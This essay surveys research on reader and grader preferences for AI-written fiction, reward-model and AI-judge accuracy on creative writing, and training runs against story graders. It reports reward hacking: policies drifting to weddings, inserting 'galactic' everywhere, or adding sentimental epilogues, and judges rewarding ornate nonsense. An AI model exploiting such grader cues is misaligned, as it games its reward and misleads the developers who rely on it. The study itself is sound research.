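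These results also suggest that ease of reading doesn't fully explain what readers like, since the AI stories in this study had longer and more elaborate sentences than the human ones. Like the stories in the kitsch study, the AI stories had conventional content, and many were about magical transformations or mysterious transactions. The question readers are asked may matter too, because they have more reason to take ornate wording as a sign of creativity when they have to rate creativity than when they have to say what they enjoyed.

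A reward model trained on these two experts' preferences would score stories higher when they differ from the others, while one trained on the 96 non-experts' preferences would score stories higher when they resemble the others. Because expert labels cost more, large datasets are more likely to reflect the non-experts' preferences.

A dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize can't settle whether literary juries behave like the two experts. One writer was accused of using AI and denies it, and nobody has proved who or what wrote the story. If a model wrote it, then experienced literary readers can also reward machine prose, and expert labels are less of a safeguard than the ratings above suggest. If the writer wrote it unaided, the accusers mistook a person's style for a machine's.

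### Poems that readers find easy

The best-known evidence that people like machine writing concerns poetry and is now mostly of historical interest. For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT-3.5 for poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and used the first five it produced for each. In one experiment, readers tried to tell a poet's real work from the imitations. They were right 46.6% of the time, according to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a Czech study of how readers receive AI poems. In the other experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, including how moving and meaningful they were, and on the whole preferred the AI poems.

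This was a change from earlier systems. The Czech study cites a 2018 test in which machine poems did better on rhyme and metre, but human poems still scored higher on emotion and readability.

Porter and Machery think readers preferred the AI poems partly because they were more straightforward. When explaining their guesses, participants wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year at most. The computer scientist Ernest Davis accepts this explanation in his reply to the study, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He finds hardly an original thought or phrase in the 50 AI poems, but he points out that the human poets were mostly difficult poets who did not write for a mass audience. He suggests that Kipling, Housman or Frost might have done better.

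His point limits what the study can show about stock emotion. The AI poems were both more conventional and easier to follow, so readers may have preferred them for their clarity rather than their clichés. The rating experiment also used only five human poems and five AI ones, and the AI poems imitated different poets from those who wrote the human poems.

Later work supports parts of the result. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates each judged whether six poems were written by a human or an AI. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human, about what guessing would produce. The participants were not asked which poems they liked, so the experiment did not repeat the comparison of preferences.

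In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalyzed Porter and Machery's data from the 230 people who rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem's quality on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human, whether or not it was. The gap in ratings between poems readers believed were human and those they believed were AI was about as large as the effect of telling other participants who the author was. The data can't show whether liking a text leads people to credit a human author or suspecting a machine makes them like it less.

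The second possibility matters for preference labels. If annotators mark down whatever seems machine-made, their labels will penalize the habits they have learned to spot but not others.

Readers liked stock feeling long before these systems existed. In the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards gave his students poems without the authors' names, and he published their comments in *Practical Criticism* (1929). He used the term "stock responses" for reactions that readers already had prepared before a poem set them off. Davis quotes George Orwell's summary of the results, in which a sentimental ballad by an army chaplain was well received while a sonnet by John Donne was not, and one student called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst he had ever read. Orwell picked the most startling comments, so they don't show how common such judgements were. But these readers were students of literature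 rather than raters paid by the hour.

### Do raters reward particular words?

The texts in all of these comparisons differ in many ways. A cleaner test would keep the content the same and vary only the suspect feature. None of the studies above did this for sentiment in fiction, but Tom Juzek and Zina Ward did something similar for vocabulary in scientific abstracts. They wanted to know whether chatbots overuse words such as "delve" because the people who rate their answers like those words.

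Their first attempt, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), failed to show this. Participants in India chose between two versions of an abstract, one with several overused words and one without. They slightly preferred the version without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two researchers suspected their materials, because forcing ChatGPT to include words like "surpasses" can make an abstract worse. An unplanned follow-up analysis found that when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the version without the overused words about 58% of the time.

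For their second attempt, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, relied on the model's own word choices. They first compared the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model to find words that had become more common. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then had the post-trained model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts, scored each version by how many of these words it contained, and kept 30 pairs whose scores differed greatly. They recruited participants mostly from Africa to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire for rating.

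The version with more of these words won 52.4% of 4,039 choices. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but the evidence is weaker than that. Their main test treats every choice as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. Their second analysis allows for this, and its results imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either side runs from about 49% to 56%, which includes an even split. (The very large test statistic that they report for this analysis checks whether the share differs from zero, not from one half.)

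Even a preference this small could do harm, if it is real. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% win rate implies a reward difference of about 0.10. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, as in earlier examples, fully optimising that reward would multiply the odds of the wordier version over the plainer one by about 2.6. This assumes that the reward model detects a difference this small, and these pairs were close to the most extreme that the researchers could find.

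Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who are short of time may judge a text by its surface, because spotting a sophisticated word is faster than working out whether the argument holds. This explanation would apply equally well to stories, where a hurried rater might notice that an old man is crying without asking whether the story has given him a reason. In their study, 158 of the 400 participants failed the attention checks and were excluded, which hints at such haste. But the explanation remains a guess, and scientific abstracts are very different from short stories.

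### If readers like it, has anything gone wrong?

One objection to treating this as a problem is that fiction is for readers, and readers in the kitsch study preferred the AI stories two times out of three. Many recognized the AI story as the more sentimental one and still enjoyed it more. An expert's judgment that a story is uncreative does not show that readers were wrong to enjoy it. Klinge and colleagues also describe a psychological theory that kitsch meets a real need, because people want familiar and undemanding things more when they feel vulnerable. If a reward model learns this preference and a language model satisfies it, the system is doing what its developers built it to do.

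This seems right for one reader and one story. The usual reply is that people read many stories, and a single comparison can't reveal a phrase or an ending that keeps recurring. Ismayilzada and colleagues found "in the heart of the" 33 times in stories by 60 AI models, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories. A lay reader who rated one of those AI stories highly for creativity wasn't judging how often the phrase appeared in the others.

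Davis found the same kind of repetition in the poems. All five imitations of T. S. Eliot contain the word "city" or "cityscape". He devised a rule that classifies a poem as machine-made if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas with one of two simple rhyme schemes. The rule is correct for about 88% of the collection, compared with 46.6% for readers judging the same poems.

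This comparison only partly supports the reply, though. Each of those readers saw five AI poems together with five by human poets and still missed the pattern. Davis thinks a few labelled examples beforehand would have been enough for them to see it. He may be right, but if readers don't notice that the poems are alike, it is harder to argue that this spoils the poems for them.

Some evidence suggests that people eventually notice and change their preference. The readers who marked down abstracts beginning with "delve" may have seen the word too often by then, and Juzek and Ward found a similar pattern for "nuanced". The wordier version won only 46.6% of choices when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Neither comparison was planned in advance, and Juzek and Ward treat both as tentative. Still, they suggest how readers who prefer a feature in individual comparisons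 could come to reject texts for it once every text has it. A reward model trained on the earlier choices would keep rewarding the feature until someone collected new ones.

Another reply is that a single comparison misses how good a story is on a second reading. Participants in the kitsch study's main experiment took about 22 minutes on average to read ten stories and answer all the questions. That is more than 200 words a minute, so few of them can have read anything twice. The instructions also told them they could vote before finishing a story if they had already decided. Under those conditions, a story that signals its emotion in the first paragraph has an advantage over one that depends on its last line. Porter and Machery similarly suggest that the human poems in their study reward close study in a way that the AI poems may not.

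But nobody in these studies went back to a text a month later, so the suggestion remains untested. The claim about sameness is similarly untested. A direct test would give the same people a new story from one model every few days, do the same with a varied set of human stories, and see which source they chose to keep reading. The outcome isn't obvious, because many people read 20 novels about the same detective and want each one to end with the murder solved.

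## Tests of reward models and AI judges on literary quality

Researchers can measure how well a grader agrees with people before using it to train a model. They collect pairs of texts for which people have picked a winner, ask the grader to choose, and count the matches. Random guessing would match people's choices about half the time. Published agreement rates for creative writing range from below 50% to above 80%, depending on who picked the winners, who wrote the texts and how the grader was trained.

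### Predicting votes on a story forum

LitBench, the Reddit dataset whose training pairs come from upvotes, also has a test set of 2,480 pairs. Its stories average 550 words. The test stories all date from 2023 or later and the training stories are all earlier, so the sets do not overlap.

Raw vote counts are noisy, so Fein and colleagues left out stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. They also left out very short and very long stories. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so a rule that always picked the longer story would have been right that often. They therefore removed more pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

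To check that this filtering helped, they trained a small reward model on each of two looser versions of the data and tested it on the balanced pairs. With 395,000 pairs that did not account for posting times, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that accounted for posting times but not length, it reached 70%, but the model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases, which the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed.

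Even after filtering, vote totals are an odd measure of quality, because a reader who upvotes one story may never have opened the other story in the pair. Fein and colleagues cite research showing that people upvote partly for social reasons, and they note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. They also read 50 pairs themselves and found that the winners often had a surprising twist, a joke or clever wordplay, while many losers felt dry and "lacked emotional qualities". The forum's readers seem to reward feeling, but an informal reading of 50 pairs can't show whether they distinguish particular emotion from formulaic emotion.

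The best of ten untrained AI judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time. Small open models agreed 58% to 66% of the time. After training on LitBench's pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model and a generative reward model both reached 78%. The 73% is close to a best case for a judge of that generation, because Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts and used the most accurate one for each family of models. Three of the six told the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes, which is a different question from which story is better.

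People wrote both stories in every LitBench pair, but a grader used in training has to compare stories written by one model. To test whether the reward model could do this, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers read each pair. They preferred the story picked as best 57% of the time and the story picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

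The 57% isn't directly comparable with the 78%, because one person's choice is noisier than a vote total. But the best and worst of 64 should be easy to tell apart, and most pairs in a training run are much closer. The reward model probably gives weaker guidance on a model's own stories than its headline accuracy suggests.

### Predictable texts against original ones

Reward models reach about 95% on RewardBench, a widely used test that emphasises safety, facts and following instructions. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) suspected that such scores mostly reflect how well the models spot mistakes. They tried to remove that advantage in their own test, WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic screen discarded about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or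 ignoring the prompt.

Annotators with eight hours of training then marked each text from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative and fit to publish, a 2 competent but predictable, a 1 written to a rigid template, and a 0 fundamentally flawed. The test included a pair only if the marks differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner. The median English winner got a 3 and the median loser a 2, so a typical English pair compares a creative text with a competent but predictable one, which makes this test unusually relevant to formulaic writing.

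Four standard reward models, which return only a number, averaged 52.7%, and fourteen AI judges averaged 53.9%. Training a policy against a grader like these would do little to favor original text over predictable text.

Ying and colleagues contrast this with a score of 81.8% for generative reward models that write out their reasoning. That figure is from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. The same model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and two other generative reward models from the same series scored between 50% and 63%. The average across all three models and both languages is about 65%.

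The standard reward models' scores also varied widely. Ying and colleagues call their average score indistinguishable from chance, but the best of the four scored 62.6% in English, which on 1,200 pairs is almost nine standard errors above chance. Another, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure with poems and stories isn't surprising. Its English results match those of a much larger reward model to the decimal in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

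Two of the paper's other claims should also be read with caution. The benchmark is supposed to match the two texts in each pair for length, but the lengths of the English winners vary about three times as much as those of the losers, so many pairs must differ considerably. The paper also emphasises that a single model's accuracy can be as low as 18.2% in one genre and far higher in another. The low score comes from Chinese poetry, which probably contains only about 11 pairs, since nearly every score reported for it is a multiple of one-eleventh.

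The eight genres also include writing such as meeting minutes and marketing emails, but most graders still did poorly on English fiction alone. The standard reward models scored between 33.9% and 62.9% and the AI judges between 40.8% and 71.0%, though RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 89.6%.

### Picking one story in four, and agreeing with screenwriters

Xia and colleagues built a harder test as part of StoryAlign. Each of its 1,133 items has one preferred story and three rejected ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best existing grader was GPT-4o, used as an AI judge, at 66.3%. The best standard reward model from another developer scored 49.7%, and WQRM, built specifically to score writing, scored 24.0%. Xia and colleagues' own reward model scored 75.0%. The language model they started from had scored 53.5% before they trained it on their 100,000 pairs.

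These results are hard to interpret because AI models helped produce the labels. Four models first scored the stories. Where their rankings agreed well enough, a majority vote set the order and a person checked it. People ranked the stories from scratch only where the models strongly disagreed. A checker may accept a ranking they would not have produced unaided, so a system could score well on the test partly by agreeing with AI judges. GPT-4o had also written some of the stories.

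A further experiment used only human rankings. Annotators ranked 16 stories by one language model for each of roughly 100 premises, and each reward model picked one of the 16 as the best. The annotators ranked the pick of Xia and colleagues' model below those of rival reward models in fewer than 30% of cases. This is better evidence that training on stories helps, because all 16 stories came from the same model, as they do in a training run.

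In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li and colleagues tested how well models predict professional screenwriters' choices on 500 pairs of story continuations. They report 68.3% accuracy for their generative reward model, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A standard reward model of the same size scored 54.1%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing on 500 pairs.

| Test | Who picked the winners | Chance | Best AI judge | Best standard reward model | Best generative reward model |
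|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Reddit voters | 50% | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Trained annotators | 50% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 81.8% |
| StoryAlign | AI models, with human checks | 25% | 66.3% | 75.0% | not tested |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Screenwriters | 50% | 62.0% | 54.1% | 68.3% |

The rows do not show which tests are harder, because the tests used different graders as well as different texts. In LitBench, StoryAlign and *Rewarding Creativity*, the best reward model was trained on data that its developers made for the purpose. No reward model in the WritingPreferenceBench row had that advantage.

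### Does reasoning help a grader?

The LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench results seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps reward models judge creative writing. On LitBench, the accuracy of Fein and colleagues' generative reward model fell from 78% to 72% when they trained it to reason before choosing. Ying and colleagues conclude from WritingPreferenceBench that judging creative writing may require written reasoning, and Li and colleagues also found that a reward model with reasoning beat one without it.

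Much of the contradiction arises because the two studies made different comparisons. Fein and colleagues trained graders with and without reasoning on the same pairs. Ying and colleagues tested finished models from several developers, with different training data, so RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's lead could come from its data or its base model rather than from reasoning. Their results also suggest that reasoning alone doesn't ensure accuracy. Two of their generative reward models reason and have 7 billion parameters, but their English scores differ by 25 points. Among the AI judges, reasoning had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.08). OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason first, scored 68.7%.

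The results of LitBench and *Rewarding Creativity* still conflict, since Li and colleagues also compared graders that they had trained themselves. The amount of training data may explain the difference. LitBench has about ten times as many training pairs as the screenwriters labelled, although Li and colleagues also added pairs on which several AI judges agreed. A standard reward model has to learn readers' taste from the verdicts, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on too few comparisons barely beat chance. A generative reward model can also use its language model's existing ability to assess pacing or dialogue. With enough verdicts, a standard reward model may learn the forum's taste, including preferences that a written critique would miss.

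The two teams also taught reasoning differently. Fein and colleagues trained their model to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70% of the time when used as a judge. Li and colleagues started with explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but kept one only if its verdict matched the screenwriters' whichever story came first, which left about 1,400. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, which raised accuracy from 63.1% to 68.3%. Reinforcement learning can't explain the whole gain over the standard reward model's 54.1%, because imitation alone had already reached 63.1%.

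How people reached their verdicts could also matter. Ying and colleagues' annotators worked from written criteria, while forum readers had none. An explanation that goes through criteria may help a judge match verdicts reached in the same way. In LitBench, judges were 14.8 points more accurate when their explanations discussed plot, but most other features of the explanations had little to do with accuracy.

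None of the three papers compares graders with and without reasoning at different numbers of training pairs, which would be the simplest test of whether scarce data is responsible. The results so far do not support a general rule that a grader judges stories better if it writes out its reasoning first.

### Full marks for machine prose

Several studies report that graders tend to prefer stories by AI models, a kind of error that an overall accuracy score doesn't show. In StoryAlign, existing graders did markedly worse when the preferred story was written by a person and the rejected ones by models. In the five-sentence stories that Ismayilzada and colleagues collected, AI judges favoured the AI writers even more strongly than lay readers did.

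Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared how people and an AI judge rate longer stories. They took 100 stories from the WritingPrompts forum and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 more each. People and an open-source AI judge rated every story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as originality and surprise. Neither knew who had written the stories. This matters because, as *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) argues, what readers find in a text depends partly on who they think wrote it.

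Human raters scored the two sets of stories nearly alike. The only statistically significant differences were in authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the AI stories. The AI judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, and on six of these, including originality and creativity, it gave all 100 AI stories a perfect 5.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
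|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The table shows clearer evidence of bias on some qualities than on others. For novelty, the judge scored the AI stories 0.70 points higher than the human stories, while people scored them 0.15 higher. For creativity, the gaps were nearly the same, at 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for people. Only the judge's creativity gap is statistically significant, because its scores hardly vary. Its preference may be larger than 0.10, since scores are capped at 5 and it gave the human stories an average of 4.90.

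Perfect marks also cause a problem in training, because if every story in a GRPO group gets a 5, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. A developer might respond by switching to pairwise comparisons, but the judge would then have to choose between stories to which it had given the same perfect score.

On the human stories, where its marks did vary, the judge agreed with people only weakly. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. People's marks for creativity correlated most strongly with marks for qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise. A policy trained to raise this judge's creativity marks might therefore gain more by adding detail than by making stories more surprising.

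Tutone and colleagues also measured how predictable each text was to the judge. The judge tended to give less predictable texts lower marks on all 11 qualities, even originality. This fits typicality bias, but AI stories are usually more predictable, so the correlation may only reflect the judge's preference for AI stories. People also gave slightly lower marks to texts that were less predictable to another language model.

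The study used only one judge, and the human and AI stories were written for different prompts. It can't show whether leading commercial models share the bias, what caused it, or whether post-training changes a judge's preferences.

### Style, mood and nonsense

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Style over Story*, studied what models value without asking them to judge finished texts. They wrote 200 short requirements for a story, 50 each about events, characters, setting and style, and asked six commercial models to choose 20 for a story plan. In 2,880 trials, the models chose style requirements 1.78 times as often as event requirements, or about seven of the 20 compared with four.

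Within style, the models most often chose "Tone & Mood", which sets a story's emotional atmosphere. They chose it more than twice as often as requirements about narrative perspective, and they rarely chose to write like a named author. Among the events, they favoured "Epistemological Transformation", which sounds similar to the epiphanies of formulaic endings, and they chose positive changes of direction about twice as often as expected by chance. Telling the models to be creative moved their settings towards the unusual and surreal but did not change their preference for style.

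A model might choose style because style is easy to carry out. To test this, Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 either for the requirements that would most improve the story or for those that would be easiest to carry out. It chose style 11% less often when asked about ease, so the preference seems to be at least partly about what makes a story good. But choosing requirements is different from judging a finished story, and a model that plans around mood might still give a low score to a story that has nothing else.

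Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, ran a more direct test. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP news agency report in The Star, describes how he gave OpenAI's GPT models increasingly far-fetched versions of a simple text. According to the copy in The News, he asked the models to rate the literary quality out of 10, and the plain version began with a man walking down a street in the rain. Heilig found that the models consistently rated "pseudo-literary" nonsense above plain text, even with their reasoning features switched on.

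In an invented example, the plain passage "The tuner lifted the lid. The keys were yellow" becomes "The tuner lifted the lid, and the yellow grammar of the keys wept its brass arithmetic into the hour," which sounds literary but means nothing. If a judge prefers the second version, a policy can raise its score by adding similar phrases to any story.

The design has an advantage over most of the tests above because it starts from one text and changes it in a chosen direction. Its weakness is that a very flat passage is easy to beat, and a person might reasonably give it a low mark for literary quality. The most useful comparison would be with readers' ratings of the same sentences. A news report is also too brief to establish how large the effect is or how far it extends to other models.

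Heilig's result seems to conflict with that of Tutone and colleagues, whose judge gave lower marks to less predictable text, because nonsense is hard to predict. The difference may come from the models or from the range of texts, since forum stories contain little of this kind of nonsense. Judges may also respond to outward signs of literary style, which polished machine prose and ornate nonsense both have and many forum stories lack. That would fit the results of Jung and colleagues, but nobody has tested it across all three settings.

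### What 78% accuracy leaves open

LitBench's best reward models disagree with the votes on 22% of pairs. Some of these disagreements may come from which readers happened to vote rather than from errors about quality. If 15% of the vote results would reverse with a fresh group of readers, a grader that was right 90% of the time about which story readers generally prefer would still match only 78% of the results.

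Even if all 22 are real errors, optimisation makes stories alike only if the errors share a cue, such as weeping, and an accuracy score doesn't measure whether they do.

The best-of-16 example from the theory of optimisation can put numbers on this. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the score is their sum, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. An accuracy of 78% gives ρ ≈ 0.77. The best of 16 stories scores about 1.77 standard deviations above average, so its quality is on average 0.77 × 1.77 ≈ 1.36 standard deviations above the mean. Its error is also higher than usual, by about 1.13 standard deviations.

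If all the error comes from weeping, weeping among the winners increases by that 1.13. The table shows this case for three accuracies from the tests above and one hypothetical accuracy. A story counts as heavily weeping if it is more than a standard deviation above average in weeping, as about 16 in 100 are before selection.

| Accuracy | Gain in quality, best of 16 | Gain in weeping, best of 16 | Heavily weeping stories per 100 winners |
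|---|---|---|---|
| 52.7% | 0.15 | 1.76 | 93 |
| 68.3% | 0.96 | 1.48 | 75 |
| 78% | 1.36 | 1.13 | 56 |
| 90% | 1.68 | 0.55 | 32 |

Even a grader with 90% accuracy would double the number of heavily weeping stories if a single cue explained its mistakes.

Training strengthens the effect. A policy trained on thousands of prompts can learn to add tears to every story, because tears raise the score every time. Such a consistent cue is much easier to exploit than scattered errors, such as a simile that the reward model overrated in one story. A long enough search might still find strange texts that exploit a grader in one particular case.

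Real graders probably fall between these extremes, but their errors seem to have something in common. Random errors can lower accuracy to chance but not reliably below it. In StoryAlign, one well-known reward model picked the preferred story in only 14.9% of 1,133 items, nearly eight standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing. The model must have been responding to something that the preferred stories tended to lack.

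Similarly, in WritingPreferenceBench, 13 of the 14 AI judges scored below 50% on English scripts. The scores suggest that there were 23 pairs and that three judges apparently got only four right. Random guessing would produce four or fewer correct answers about once in 770 attempts. The sample is small, and the genre stands out partly because its results are the most extreme, but judges from several companies erred in the same direction, tending to prefer the script that annotators had found more predictable or otherwise weaker. If such errors are widely shared, averaging several judges won't remove them, just as combining reward models did not remove every exploit in work by Eisenstein and colleagues.

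None of this identifies the cue, which could be length, polish, explicit emotion or a mixture. Researchers routinely check only for length, and the reward model that reached 70% while favouring longer stories shows why that check is needed. Fein and colleagues could remove the length bias because they knew to measure length.

### Emotional cues have no test of their own

None of these tests changes only a story's emotional cues to measure how a grader responds. WritingPreferenceBench comes closest, since it is meant to cover emotional resonance, but it combines emotion with creativity and style in a single mark. The StoryAlign test sorts its items by five qualities, including coherence and characterisation, but emotion isn't one of them, nor is it among Tutone and colleagues' 11 qualities. The written analysis from Li and colleagues' reward model covers emotional engagement, but the test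 checks only the model's final choice.

The evidence that graders reward stock emotion in particular is therefore indirect. LitBench's winners seemed to have more feeling than its losers, models that plan stories put mood ahead of plot, and some graders favour machine prose, which some readers find more sentimental. Each of these observations also has explanations unrelated to sentiment.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A writer could prepare several versions of the same piano-tuner story, with the same events and nearly the same length. In one, the old man complains that the A is now in tune. In another, he weeps and says that she used to play for him. A third could have both the complaint and the tears, to show whether tears raise the score even when the story already has the specific detail. Readers and graders would then choose between versions like these for a few hundred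 stories by different writers.

The important result would be the difference between how often readers and the grader chose the version with tears. If both chose it 60% of the time, the grader would have learned readers' taste correctly. If readers chose it 60% of the time and the grader 85%, the grader would have exaggerated a mild preference. An accuracy score can't reliably distinguish these cases, because a grader that always picks the more popular version gets the highest possible accuracy even when 40% of readers would have chosen the other one.

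## Experiments that train a model against a story grader

A test of a grader's accuracy uses existing texts. During training, the policy learns to write new texts that its grader scores highly, and these can end up very different from the texts the grader was trained on. To see what they look like and whether they are good, researchers need to run the training and measure quality with something other than the grader's score.

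### Smiles and weddings

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) gave GPT-2, a very small language model by today's standards, fiction passages of 32 to 64 tokens from a collection of books and had it write the next 24 tokens. Paid labellers saw four continuations of each passage and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a separate task, the most "vividly descriptive" one. For each task, the researchers trained a reward model on about 5,000 of these choices, then trained GPT-2 to score higher on it.

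Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% of the time for description. These labellers came from the same company as those whose choices had trained the reward model, so the result mainly shows that GPT-2 had learned to write what that company's labellers liked.

The paper prints a few randomly chosen continuations. In one passage, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The original GPT-2 continues with dialogue each time, and nobody smiles. The model trained for happiness makes the constable smile in all three continuations, and in one his eyes also twinkle. The model trained for vivid description describes bodies instead, and its three continuations of another passage include eyes wide in the moonlight, a hand on a sword and a nose wrinkled in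 disapproval.

The labellers wanted happy sentences, and a smile is the quickest way to write one in 24 tokens, so this isn't reward hacking. But the experiment suggests that a model can learn a stock cue even from judges who often disagree. On the happiness task, the researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of the four-way choices and with the hired labellers on only 38%, where guessing would give 25%. Even so, training on 5,000 choices was enough, and 20,000 worked no better. Personal preferences probably cancel out over thousands of choices, while a cue that almost everyone recognises as happy keeps being chosen.

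Labellers can also reward whatever is easiest to check. In a companion experiment on summaries, the trained model mostly copied whole sentences from its source. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news articles and 96% of the time for Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying, a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

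In the story tasks, the labellers judged only style, so the researchers relied on a KL penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. In the happiness task, they adjusted the penalty during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats. A typical continuation was therefore about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable under the trained model as under the original, which averages to a factor of only about 1.5 for each of its 24 tokens.

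Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, has described how OpenAI accidentally overoptimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The researcher janus retells his account in the online post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). Whatever opening the model received from a fiction dataset, its continuation ended up at a wedding party. The story usually got there smoothly and made sense, but at least once the model ended the story in progress with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

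Here a stock emotion and a formulaic transition appear together. The reward model probably classified weddings as happy with higher confidence than it did other events. If so, a wedding would be the highest-scoring continuation however the story began.

The anecdote is weak evidence, because janus is reporting from memory what Christiano said and gives no sample stories. Overoptimisation can also produce a formula that is neither polished nor sentimental. The same post describes a summarising model that OpenAI had overoptimised, which wrote every summary to one crude template with recurring misspellings such as "postponees".

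A model's tendency to end its stories the same way, such as with a wedding, may not show up in the usual statistics on how predictable each next token is. A commenter on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, a later post, compares such a model to a grandmaster playing a mediocre opponent. The grandmaster may have many good moves at every turn, but they all lead to victory. The model can likewise vary its wording and still end the story with a wedding.

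### Two hundred steps against a story reward model

Baldo and colleagues ran a much fuller experiment with a current model and complete stories. They started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an openly available model that had already been post-trained, and trained it for 200 steps using LitBench's 12,414 training prompts. The grader was a Bradley–Terry reward model from LitBench, trained on Reddit upvotes.

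Their outside measure was EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, a benchmark in which an AI judge marks a model's fiction. At intervals during training, the policy wrote 96 stories, three for each of 32 prompts. The judge, the large language model GLM 5.2, marked every story on 22 criteria, nine of which describe faults. The benchmark averages these marks and rescales the result to a score from 0 to 100.

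The reward kept rising throughout training, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and had fallen to 54.8 by step 200. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with general instructions. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, which tends to make a fall from the peak look larger than it is. The paper also reports only one such run for fiction.

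The researchers also tested the policy on 971 prompts that it had not trained on. By the end of training, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. EQ-Bench scores each story separately, so this repetition lowers the score only if it makes individual stories worse. A four-point fall could therefore accompany a much larger loss of variety.

The paper doesn't explain why the word was "galactic". Perhaps readers of r/WritingPrompts, the forum that the prompts came from, upvote science fiction, and the reward model learned to favour its vocabulary. Qwen3.5 also writes out its reasoning before each story, and the share of these notes that named the forum rose from 1% to 59% during training. The reward model never sees the notes, but naming the forum may have helped the policy write the kind of story that the forum's readers had upvoted.

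### Sentimental endings and very large sheep

To find out what else the reward model encouraged, Baldo and colleagues did a second run in which GLM 5.2 regularly read some of the stories and listed their bad habits. It found 15 over the 200 steps. The table shows the ones most directly related to emotion and transitions, with the step when GLM 5.2 first listed each one.

| Step | Habit | What the stories did |
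|---|---|---|
| 45 | Excessive length | Continued past the natural ending with repeated epilogues and time-skips |
| 50 | Sentimental epilogue | Went over the feelings again after the resolution and closed on a poetic line that restated the theme |
| 85 | World as metaphor | Built a whole society as an allegory for one lesson about pain, authenticity or connection |
| 95 | Instant conversion | Had a sceptic or villain give in within one scene, often in tears or awe after a short speech |
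| 135 | Hidden heroism | Removed the hero's guilt by revealing that a harmful act had secretly saved many lives |
| 180 | Stacked revelations | Followed each revelation immediately with another, long after the reader had grasped the idea |

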